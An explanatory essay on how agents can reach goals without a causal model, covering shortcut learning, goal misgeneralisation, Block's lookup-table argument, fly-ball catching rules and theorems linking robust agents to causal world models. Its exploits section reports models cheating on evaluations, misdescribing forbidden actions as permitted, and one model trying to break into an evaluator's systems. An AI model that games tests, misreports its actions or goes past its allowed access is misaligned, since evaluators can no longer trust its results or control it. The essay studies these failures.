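# Success for the Wrong Reasons: Reaching Goals Without a Causal Model

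## What it means to succeed without a causal model

An agent succeeds without a causal model when it reaches its goal but has no correct representation of how its actions bring that goal about. The agent can be an animal, a person or a computer program. Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s, tapped out the answers to sums by watching for small movements in the people questioning him. Similarly, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier, a program that learns to name what a photograph shows, that identified cows well in ordinary pictures but failed when the cow was not on grass, because it had learned to detect grass.

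A horse that could add would have earned the same applause, and a program that recognised cows by their shape would have earned the same marks. Two agents can therefore score alike even if only one of them knows why its actions work. How could anyone tell them apart, and why would the difference matter if both score well?

### Two levers and a lamp

In an invented example, an agent stands before a closed door with two levers. On each trial, a technician picks one lever at random and connects it to the latch with rods. Pulling that lever opens the door, and pulling the other does nothing. Above each lever is a lamp that is not connected to the latch. The technician lights the lamp above the working lever, but in one trial out of twenty lights the wrong one by mistake.

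One agent learns to pull whichever lever has the light above it, and opens the door in 95% of trials. Another looks at the rods connecting the levers to the latch and works out which lever moves it. The rods are hard to see, so this agent misreads them in 10% of trials and opens the door in the other 90%.

The agent that inspects the linkage has a causal model, which is a representation of what produces what that lets it work out what would happen if something changed. It would expect the right lever to open the door if someone moved the rods there from the left lever, and it would expect unscrewing both bulbs to make no difference. The lamp-follower has no basis for either expectation. It has a shortcut, or hack, which is a rule that succeeds in the conditions met so far by relying on a feature that doesn't cause the success. It might also have a world model of sorts, meaning a representation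 that predicts the next state of the environment from the present state and an action. In this room, it can correctly predict that pulling the left lever will open the door when the left lamp is on. But a world model need not capture every causal relation, and this one omits the rods' role in connecting the lever to the door.

An evaluator who gives each agent 100 trials will usually see the lamp-follower win, though luck will put the linkage-inspector ahead about 7 times in 100. Ten thousand trials would all but remove the luck. They would also make the evaluator nearly certain of the wrong answer, if the aim was to find out which agent understands the door. A breakdown of 1,000 typical trials locates the trouble:

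| Doors opened | Lamp correct (950 trials) | Lamp wrong (50 trials) | All 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp-follower | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Linkage-inspector | 855 | 45 | 900 |

The lamp-follower never opens the door in the 50 trials where the technician made a mistake. An evaluator who looked only at those trials could tell that it relies on the lamps, but would have to suspect the lamps already to single those trials out. If the technician had made no mistakes, there would be no such trials.

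A surer method is an intervention, a change made from outside to one part of a system that leaves the rest of its workings as they were. The evaluator takes over the lamp switches and tosses a coin to decide which lamp to light. The lamp-follower now scores 50%, and the linkage-inspector still scores 90%. The standard notation for an intervention that sets X to the value x is do(X = x), and it keeps two easily confused quantities apart:

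- P(left lever works | left lamp is lit) = 0.95
- P(left lever works | do(left lamp = lit)) = 0.50

The upper line is what an onlooker can expect on seeing the technician's lamp. The lower line is what the onlooker can expect after lighting the lamp by hand. This is no better than a guess, because lighting the lamp doesn't affect the rods. But connecting the left lever to the latch by hand makes the probability 1.

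More generally, if the lit lamp marks the working lever in a fraction q of trials, the lamp-follower scores q, and the linkage-inspector scores 0.9 whatever q is. The lamp-follower scores higher only when q is above 0.9, so their ranking depends as much on the room as on the agents.

Setting the lamps at random is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is tested or used. Many other shifts would not expose the lamp-follower, which would still score 95% if the evaluator repainted the door or dimmed the room. To tell the agents apart, the evaluator has to separate the cue from the cause, which requires a guess about what the cue is. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network that learned to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: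 go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position, since stars always sat in one pair of corners and moons in the other. Testing the network on more pictures of the same kind could not show which rule it was using. Varying the size of the objects would make pixel-counting fail but would not affect the position rule. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers controlled for it.

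The learner relied on the lamp because training selects rules by their score, and the rule that used the lamp scored higher. Geirhos and colleagues add that the most common training objective for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that larger datasets rarely remove shortcut opportunities.

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) built something very close to the lamp in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They trained networks to sort handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), and coloured every digit red or green. The figures here come from *Fishr* (2021), a later paper that reuses the experiment. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a rule that read the shape perfectly could score only 75%. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of one training set, 80% of another and only 10% of the test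 set. A network trained only to minimise its training errors relied mainly on colour, so it scored well in training and worse than chance in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues also tried a training method that treats the difference between the two training sets as a sign that colour is unreliable. The network trained this way did worse than the first in training but better in the test, the same reversal as with the levers. However, the researchers knew exactly what to reverse in the test because they had planted the colour cue, and evaluators of ordinary systems seldom have that knowledge.

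The gap in all these cases is between performance and competence, a distinction long used by linguists and psychologists. Performance is a system's observable behavior, such as its score on a test. Competence is the general ability that the test is supposed to measure. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has spent weeks immersed in the history of Hannibal, and Bob, who memorized the chapter the night before. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, with three answers to choose from, and Bob gets the better grade. A competent system can still make mistakes, as the linkage-inspector does when it misreads the rods one time in ten.

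Even so, shortcuts may not keep working indefinitely. If an agent maintained its score through every rearrangement of lamps, rods and levers, its success would be hard to explain without a causal model, and there are theorems that make this precise.

### Ignorance, exploits and wrong goals

A drop to 50% under random lamps is evidence that an agent doesn't understand the linkage, but it isn't proof. Another agent could understand the linkage perfectly well but have learned to pursue the light instead of the open door, because the two went together so reliably in training that pursuing either earned nearly the same reward. This light-seeker pulls the lit lever every time. On lamp trials, it therefore has the same policy (the complete rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions) as the lamp-follower, and it also scores 95% and then 50%.

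AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They do not count this as goal misgeneralisation, because it was a failure of ability.

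By their definition, a system counts as one only if it is capable of the intended task in the new conditions. They provisionally propose that a system has a capability if a little more training or a different prompt brings it out quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. This distinguishes the two lever-pullers. If both are rewarded for opening the door with the lamps off, the light-seeker should succeed almost at once, while the lamp-follower still has to learn the whole linkage.

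In practice, a wrong goal can be hard to tell apart from a shortcut. "Follow the partner" can describe either, since the partner's path was a cue that went along with reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) notes that such agents resemble classifiers that use unreliable features. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally. Animal psychologists are stricter and call an action "goal-directed" only if it depends both on knowing what the action brings about and on wanting that outcome. So saying that an agent has a good model and a wrong goal involves two claims, and skilful movement is only partial evidence that the model is good.

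A knowing exploit is a different case. Suppose an agent works out that its score comes from a sensor on the door frame and holds a magnet to the sensor. It scores 100%, but the door stays shut. Unlike the lamp-follower, this agent correctly represents how the test works.

Much of the technical literature instead classifies these cases by the role of the designer's feedback. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, who apply causal models to AI safety, use "reward hacking" for cases where a flawed objective lets a system score well without doing the intended task. They use "misgeneralisation" for cases where a system extrapolates in an unintended way from feedback that may be correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both faults can occur together. This classification leaves open what the system knows, since a system can hack a reward without knowing it.

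### The boat that went in circles

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its path to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

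Hitting targets really does produce points, so it was not a shortcut with respect to points. The feedback itself rewarded targets, so the agent's goal was not misgeneralised in the sense of Shah and colleagues either. To exploit the score knowingly, the agent would have had to represent that the score was supposed to stand for performance in a race, and nothing in its training called for that. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, argues that simple early systems like this one found high-scoring behaviour "more or less by accident" and that training then reinforced it. This is plausible for an agent from 2016, but it is a judgement about such systems in general rather than a measurement of this agent.

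Even the narrower question of whether the agent kept track of the targets is unresolved. A fixed steering loop that happened to match the interval between the targets' returns would look the same. Delaying their return by a few seconds would help distinguish the two, because a fixed loop would arrive too early, while an agent that tracked the targets would adjust. OpenAI's account reports the behaviour and the score but no such test.

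Rogero argues that exploits by recent language models often look deliberate. The AI safety firm Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 that agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% with Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the worst figure from the same test as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of that cheating may be due to ignorance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in every model it examined, but its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word without implying an intent to deceive. When asked about a forbidden action, models often described it as a permitted one, and AISI allows that they may have genuinely misunderstood.

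### What a misjudgement costs

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue their designers' intended aims, have reason to worry about both overrating and underrating a system's understanding. Someone who overrates it will trust the system too much. For example, someone impressed by the lamp-follower's 95% might put it to work in a building where another technician wires the lamps. This problem already affects real evaluations. Rogero reports that METR, an organisation that tests new models, found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks that it did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities. AISI expects the danger to be greatest where success is hard to verify, and names AI safety research as one such field.

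Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan that we should not credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. The rule is a sensible default, but it guards only against overrating systems, and they acknowledge that neural networks may well acquire high-level abilities.

Underrating an agent's ability can falsely reassure an evaluator. One who watches the light-seeker fall to 50% may conclude that it cannot work doors, and leave it unsupervised with a door that should stay shut. The agent can still work doors, and a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues note that in the sphere world, an agent acting at random would usually have finished with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas the one that competently followed the anti-expert finished far below zero. Incompetence and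 a wrong goal also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its world. A better model will probably help if the agent is merely incompetent in new conditions, but it can make things worse if the goal is wrong, because the agent then pursues that goal more capably.

A failing score may reveal little about a model's abilities, as one of AISI's own tests showed. A configuration error had left a cybersecurity task with no solution. The model under test tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert, but it failed and did no damage. An evaluator who saw only the task result would have recorded a failure without learning that the model could make such an attempt.

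## Thought experiments: can behaviour alone show understanding?

An evaluator might hope to prevent such misjudgements by testing more. The lamp-follower would have failed if someone had tried it with every arrangement of lamps, rods and levers. Perhaps, then, a system that behaved correctly in every possible case would have to understand what it was doing. Philosophers have examined this idea by imagining machines that behave perfectly, as no real machine can.

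### A reply for every conversation

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even perfect behaviour would not be enough. His target was a view that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so Block improved the view before attacking it. In his version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, and Block granted for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible" without circularity. He then argued as follows:

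1. English has finitely many words, so there are only finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour.
2. Some of those strings are conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. A very large and clever team could, in principle, list them all.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same with the whole exchange so far after each new remark.
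4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, so it is intelligent by the definition.
5. Yet all it does is search a list. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.
6. The capacity for sensible replies is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

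The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Block supports this step with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are excellent, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess.

No question about the door with two levers would expose Block's machine. It would even answer correctly when asked what would happen if someone moved the rods, because the programmers would have stored that answer too. An intervention on the machine itself would be more revealing. If someone erased every conversation about levers, the machine could not work out the missing replies from the rest of its list. (A table of actions that covered every situation would also satisfy the theorems in the next section, which concern what an agent does and not how it stores its policy.)

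An obvious reply is that such a table would be too large to exist. Block himself estimates its size, starting from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

He also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge could say at each point. On the same assumptions, a one-question exchange needs 10¹⁵ stored replies. At 100 characters each, they would take up about 100 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold. Two questions need 10³⁰ replies, and six need 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

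Block answers that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. This is a good defence, but it limits what an evaluator can learn from the example. A lookup table for an hour of sensible conversation about anything would not fit in the universe, so a real system with that ability would have to produce its replies by a far more compact method. That method might be a causal model or a collection of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules that together produce correct behaviour without one general procedure. Block suggests that a small table plus some verbal tricks might match ordinary people, who get bored and misread questions.

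When Block presented an early version of the argument in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different repair. A system would count as intelligent only if it replied sensibly while avoiding exponential explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the resources required. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also described a machine that avoids the explosion by computing the motion of every particle in a person's body to predict what the person would type. He thinks this machine would not be intelligent either, but admits that his argument is incomplete. The machine is harder to dismiss than the table because it would contain an extremely detailed causal model, though of the person and not of whatever the person was talking about.

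Critics can also object that only someone who understood conversation could have compiled the table. Block agrees that his programmers are intelligent, but adds in a footnote that an identical table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as stupid. This answers the objection logically, but such an accident is so unlikely that anyone who found a working table could safely infer that somebody had understood the conversations in it, though not that the machine had.

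*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. A critic looking for a flaw in that behaviour might ask about this morning's news, which no recording could cover. Block had already answered that the programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, and that such a person would still be intelligent.

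### A calculator made of stored sums

Block's programmers know exactly what a sensible conversation is, but in *Artificial Addition* (2007), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who try to build calculators without knowing how they themselves add, an ability they evolved. Their experts type in sums one at a time, for numbers from zero to one hundred. Anyone who enters "two hundred plus two hundred" gets "Error: Outrange". Other experts build machines that specialise in the numbers between twenty and thirty. The leading authorities think a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old is at least a century away.

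The story implies that needing new entries for each new range of cases is a sign of missing understanding. An addition table for the whole numbers from zero to one hundred holds 101 × 101 = 10,201 sums. Extending it to two hundred takes another 30,200, and none of the old entries helps to fill in the new ones. The method children learn at school needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

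In a sequel, *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky turns this into a test of whether you could regenerate a piece of knowledge if someone deleted it from your mind. The calculator cannot recover "seven plus six equals thirteen" until a person types it in again, whereas someone who can count can work it out. He also describes a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and removes one for each that returns. An apprentice can follow this routine without knowing why it works, but won't know what to do after accidentally dropping in an extra pebble. Working out what the extra pebble changed and how to undo it takes a causal model, which the shepherd has.

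However, whether a system needs new entries doesn't reliably show whether it understands. People who understand addition still fail to add forty-digit numbers in their heads because they lose track of the digits. A pupil can also carry digits correctly for numbers of any size without knowing why carrying works. The need for new entries distinguishes stored cases from a general procedure, and researchers have to look inside real networks to see which of the two the networks use for arithmetic.

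Yudkowsky also concluded that builders' clever ways around their own ignorance "never work", but this has aged badly. One of the hopeless proposals in his story is to train neural networks to do arithmetic without their creators ever understanding how they do it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and that researchers still disagree about how such models get their answers.

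### Competence without comprehension

Dennett regarded the pupil who carries digits by rote as the normal case. He called this "competence without comprehension" and developed the idea at length in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. Natural selection produces wings and eyes without understanding anything, termites build elaborate mounds without a plan, and Alan Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett accepted that people comprehend things, but he thought comprehension comes in degrees and is made out of many uncomprehending competences. He therefore saw little sense in looking for one extra ingredient that a competent system might lack.

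Roboticists tried a similar idea in the laboratory. Rodney Brooks's *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes mobile robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision and without planning from an internal model of their surroundings. Most AI researchers of the 1980s expected an intelligent robot to build such a model and plan with it before acting. Brooks's robots instead ran several simple control systems in parallel, each connected directly to sensors and motors. One kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

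Brooks had shown that a robot can get around a changing building without a central model of it. But avoiding furniture is a modest achievement, and it doesn't require working out what would happen if someone rearranged the building. Brooks's position was also less extreme than his title, *Intelligence without Representation*, suggests. According to a 2020 retrospective with the same title, he later remarked that critics often took him to be advocating "absolutely no representation". He objected to the detailed, objective models that AI researchers of the time thought necessary.

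### How an outfielder catches a ball

In 1968 Seville Chapman proposed a rule for catching a high ball in baseball that requires no prediction, even though the task seems to need a model. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* sets out the traditional explanation, in which the fielder sees the ball's initial speed and direction, internally simulates its flight, and goes to where it will land.

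Suppose the ball is coming straight towards the fielder. Let *h* be its height above the fielder's eyes, *d* the horizontal distance between them, and γ the angle at which the fielder looks up, so that tan γ = *h*/*d*. Chapman's rule is to run so that tan γ increases at a constant rate. If it starts to increase faster, the ball will pass overhead and the fielder should back up. If the increase slows, the ball will drop short and the fielder should run in. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

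The rule works because of geometry. If tan γ grows at a constant rate *c* from the moment of the hit, then tan γ = *ct*, and so *d* = *h*/(*ct*). When the ball comes back down to eye height, *h* is zero, so *d* is also zero and the fielder is standing where the ball is. This reasoning doesn't depend on gravity or air resistance, which affect only the path the fielder has to run. Without air resistance, a ball that stays up for *T* seconds has height *h* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so *d* = *g*(*T* − *t*)/(2*c*). This distance shrinks at a constant rate, so the fielder can run at a constant speed. For instance, a ball that travels forward at 20 metres per second for 4 seconds lands 80 metres away. A fielder who starts at 90 metres and follows the rule will jog in at 2.5 metres per second and arrive on time.

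Chapman thought that air resistance and spin hardly mattered. McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008) point out in *Paradoxical pop-ups* that he was wrong, but that the rule still works. In their simulations of realistic outfield hits, a fielder who follows the rule runs a smooth path to the ball, because continual small adjustments of speed make up for the air's effects on the ball. They also cite evidence that dogs use the rule to catch Frisbees and that it works in mobile robots.

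Chapman's rule is neither a shortcut, like following the lamp, nor a causal model. The technician could light either lamp without touching the rods, but nobody can change the fielder's angle of sight without moving the ball or the fielder, short of faking what the fielder sees. Running so as to control that angle is also what gets the fielder to the ball. The rule isn't a causal model because it can't be used to work out where the ball would have landed if the batter had hit it harder. Nor can a fielder use it to judge whether a ball is within reach, and Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, conclude that people judge this in some other way.

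The rule also has trouble with some pop-ups, which are very high infield hits. Strong backspin slows the ball's forward motion on the way up and speeds it up again on the way down, and in simulations by McBeath and colleagues the most extreme pop-up flew in a complete loop. When one came down near the fielder's starting point, a simulated fielder following the rule ran too far in and then lurched backwards in the last second. Professional infielders also dance about under such balls, and former major league players told the researchers that the model matched their experience, although the study did not track real players' running paths. McBeath and colleagues suggest that players learn the technique as children, on low hits that follow nearly parabolic paths, and later face 120-foot pop-ups. This distribution shift doesn't break the link between cue and success, because the equation *d* =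 *h*/(*ct*) still holds for a looping ball, but the fielder has to change direction too abruptly to follow it comfortably.

It is harder to show that people use the rule than to show that it would work. McLeod, Reed and Dienes found that a simulated fielder using a version of it took a path indistinguishable from those of real fielders. This is weak evidence that people use the rule, because a fielder who predicted the landing place could often run in much the same way. The Brown University psychologist William Warren and two colleagues therefore used virtual reality to send balls along physically impossible trajectories. Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010) reports that the players ran forwards or backwards to cancel the optical acceleration. Warren told Brown University (2010) that this went against theories in which people carry a model of the world and its physical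 laws in their heads.

A more recent experiment suggests, by contrast, that fielders do predict where the ball will land. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) varied gravity by 10% in virtual reality and analysed how eleven people ran. Their movements and timing fitted a model that continually updates a prediction of the landing place, using what the fielder sees together with built-in values for gravity and ball size. However, the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight and participants had to indicate when it would land, so the task itself required some prediction. People may well use both methods, depending on what they can see and what they have to do.

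### Why observers see more than is there

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed that very simple machines can behave in ways that seem to need a mind. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, he imagined small carts with a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each back wheel. More light on a sensor makes the motor wired to it run faster. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, and the cart veers away. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits it. Braitenberg called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive, though neither contains anything that represents a lamp or an enemy. He argued that people who see only the behaviour will usually imagine something more complicated than the wiring. An observer could test for a model by putting a pane of glass in front of the lamp. The aggressive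 cart would push against the glass indefinitely, while an agent with a model of the room could go around it.

People are more tempted to infer understanding from behaviour when the behaviour involves language. Block describes ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. It imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

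Programmers can fool themselves in the same way. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then took the names as evidence of what the parts did. He recommended calling the main loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it "implements some part of understanding". The Quanta Magazine essay suggests being equally suspicious of "reasoning" and "thinking tokens" as names for what language models produce.

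Renaming a program's parts removes a bad reason for believing that it understands, but doesn't show that it lacks understanding. Describing the parts can mislead as much as giving them flattering names. The philosopher William Lycan made this objection to another of Block's examples. Someone who shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a person's brain would see only particles bouncing about, and might find it absurd that these events had anything to do with experience. Block conceded that the change of viewpoint does alter people's intuitions. He attributed his own machine's stupidity to its extremely simple processing, which is a better reason than the mere fact that it is a machine.

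A single coherent example is enough to refute the claim that sensible behaviour guarantees understanding, and a robot that catches balls by Chapman's rule is enough to show that catching doesn't require a model of the ball's flight. Neither example shows how any other system works. Block imagined a critic asking how he could be sure that people are not string-searching machines too. He answered by appealing to common sense and to experiments in cognitive psychology journals rather than to another thought experiment.

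## Theorems: when success requires a model of the world

Several researchers have worked in the opposite direction from Block. They assume that an agent does well over some range of conditions and work out what information its policy must contain. The amount of information required depends heavily on that range.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers regulators, which hold something steady against disturbances. The standard example is a thermostat that responds to changes in the temperature outside, which *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* also uses. Conant and Ashby claimed that a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with the system it regulates,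 meaning that the two have matching structures. They concluded that making a model is necessary.

The theorem itself proves only that the simplest of the most successful regulators is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state of the system. Success is measured by the entropy of the outcome, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby call the regulator's rule a model of the system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that this rule may prescribe the same action in every state. Suppose the technician in the room with two levers connects both of them to the latch, and let the state of the system be whichever lamp is lit. An agent that always pulls the left lever opens the door every time, so the entropy is zero, and "always pull left" counts as a model of the room by Conant and Ashby's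 standard. An agent that never touches a lever also achieves zero entropy, because the door always stays shut.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics. He argued that its claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later dropped the assumption that the system's state and the regulator's action fully determine the outcome. This extends the theorem to noisy systems, but the best response to a noisy system can also be constant.

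### Coping with every local change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, require much more of the agent. They model its environment as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each effect given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff.

Local interventions then change the environment, each altering one variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Examples include fixing the variable at one value, as in do(X = x), moving an object two metres to the left, and swapping "on" and "off". A mixture is a random choice among several local interventions. The agent knows the probability of each intervention in the mixture but does not train under it.

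An agent's regret is how much worse it does than the best possible agent in the same situation. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policy determines the causal model. Someone who knows the variables, the payoff rule and what the agent would do in each case can reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for everything that influences the payoff, including variables the agent never observes.

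The proof relies on two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. This is true of naming the animal in a photograph but not of steering a car. It is also true of the two-lever task if opening the door counts as the payoff, because pulling a lever doesn't change which lever the rods connect. The second assumption is that the best policy depends on how the surroundings are distributed. Without it, one fixed habit could succeed everywhere, as it does when both levers work.

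Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions have measure zero, so an environment whose probabilities and payoffs were drawn from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of being one. In Richens and Everitt's example, one variable controls how widely a payoff fluctuates but never changes its average. The agent cares only about the average, so nothing about that variable can be inferred from its choices. "Almost all" is less reassuring for engineered environments than for random ones, because engineers often deliberately balance one effect exactly against another.

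### How a change of mind reveals a probability

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's best choice flips. Suppose an evaluator in the lever room now decides which lever the rods connect, choosing the left with probability *q* and the right otherwise. The technician still lights the lamps, correctly in 95% of trials. The agent knows *q* and can see the lamps but not the rods.

When the left lamp is lit, there are two possibilities:

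- The left lever works and the lamp is correct, which has probability 0.95*q*.
- The right lever works and the lamp is wrong, which has probability 0.05(1 − *q*).

The two are equal when *q* = 0.05. As the evaluator lowers *q* from 1 towards 0, an agent with no regret will keep pulling left under a left lamp until *q* reaches 0.05, and then switch. An evaluator who didn't know how reliable the lamps were could calculate it from the value of *q* at the switch, as 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, assuming mistakes are equally common for both levers.

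The switch also shows the direction of causation. Suppose that in a second room the technician lights a lamp at random, and a motor then connects the lever below it in 95% of trials. The two rooms look identical to an onlooker. But when the evaluator sets the rods by hand in the second room, the lamps become irrelevant, and the agent should switch at *q* = 0.5. An agent that switches at the right point in each room must have a policy that reflects the difference between them.

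The lamp-follower never switches, and it fails whenever the lamp is wrong, so its regret is far too high for the theorem to apply.

To recover a larger causal model, Richens and Everitt hold every variable but one fixed and use flips in the agent's choice to find the free variable's probabilities. If these probabilities change when they alter one of the fixed variables, there is an arrow from the altered variable to the free one. The procedure begins with the direct causes of the payoff and works backwards through their causes. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, they used the agents' choices to estimate the arrows and the probabilities.

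Real agents have some regret, so they may not switch levers exactly when the best choice changes. In the first lever room, an agent that chooses the wrong lever under a left lamp adds |*q* − 0.05| to its regret, averaged over all trials. An agent whose regret never exceeds 0.02 must therefore switch between *q* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.07, and the evaluator would estimate the lamps' reliability as between 93% and 97%. Doubling the permitted regret doubles the possible error. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows linearly with regret while regret is small, though the recovered model may omit weak causal links.

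They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret. The information in a causal model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for coping with every local change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor can't relearn the job by experimenting on the patients, and so has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

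This equivalence also limits what training can achieve. An agent that has only watched the untouched lever room cannot learn whether the rods determine the lamps or the lamps determine the rods. So no training method can guarantee that the agent will cope when someone sets the rods by hand, unless the method builds in the right assumption. The network that sorted digits by colour in *Invariant Risk Minimization* faced a similar problem.

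### Pursuing many goals in one world

An agent might instead pursue a wide variety of goals in an unchanging world. Richens and colleagues consider worlds with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The full set of these transition probabilities is a world model.

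The goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next moment". The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot would choose whichever was more likely to succeed. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

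Let P be a transition probability and P̂ the estimate that someone can extract from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues prove that for any depth above 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, so that P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

| Goal depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
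| 500 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The first row guarantees nothing, because every estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5. The last row shows that an agent achieving 500-step goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still carry as much information about this transition as an agent that is nearly perfect at 50-step goals.

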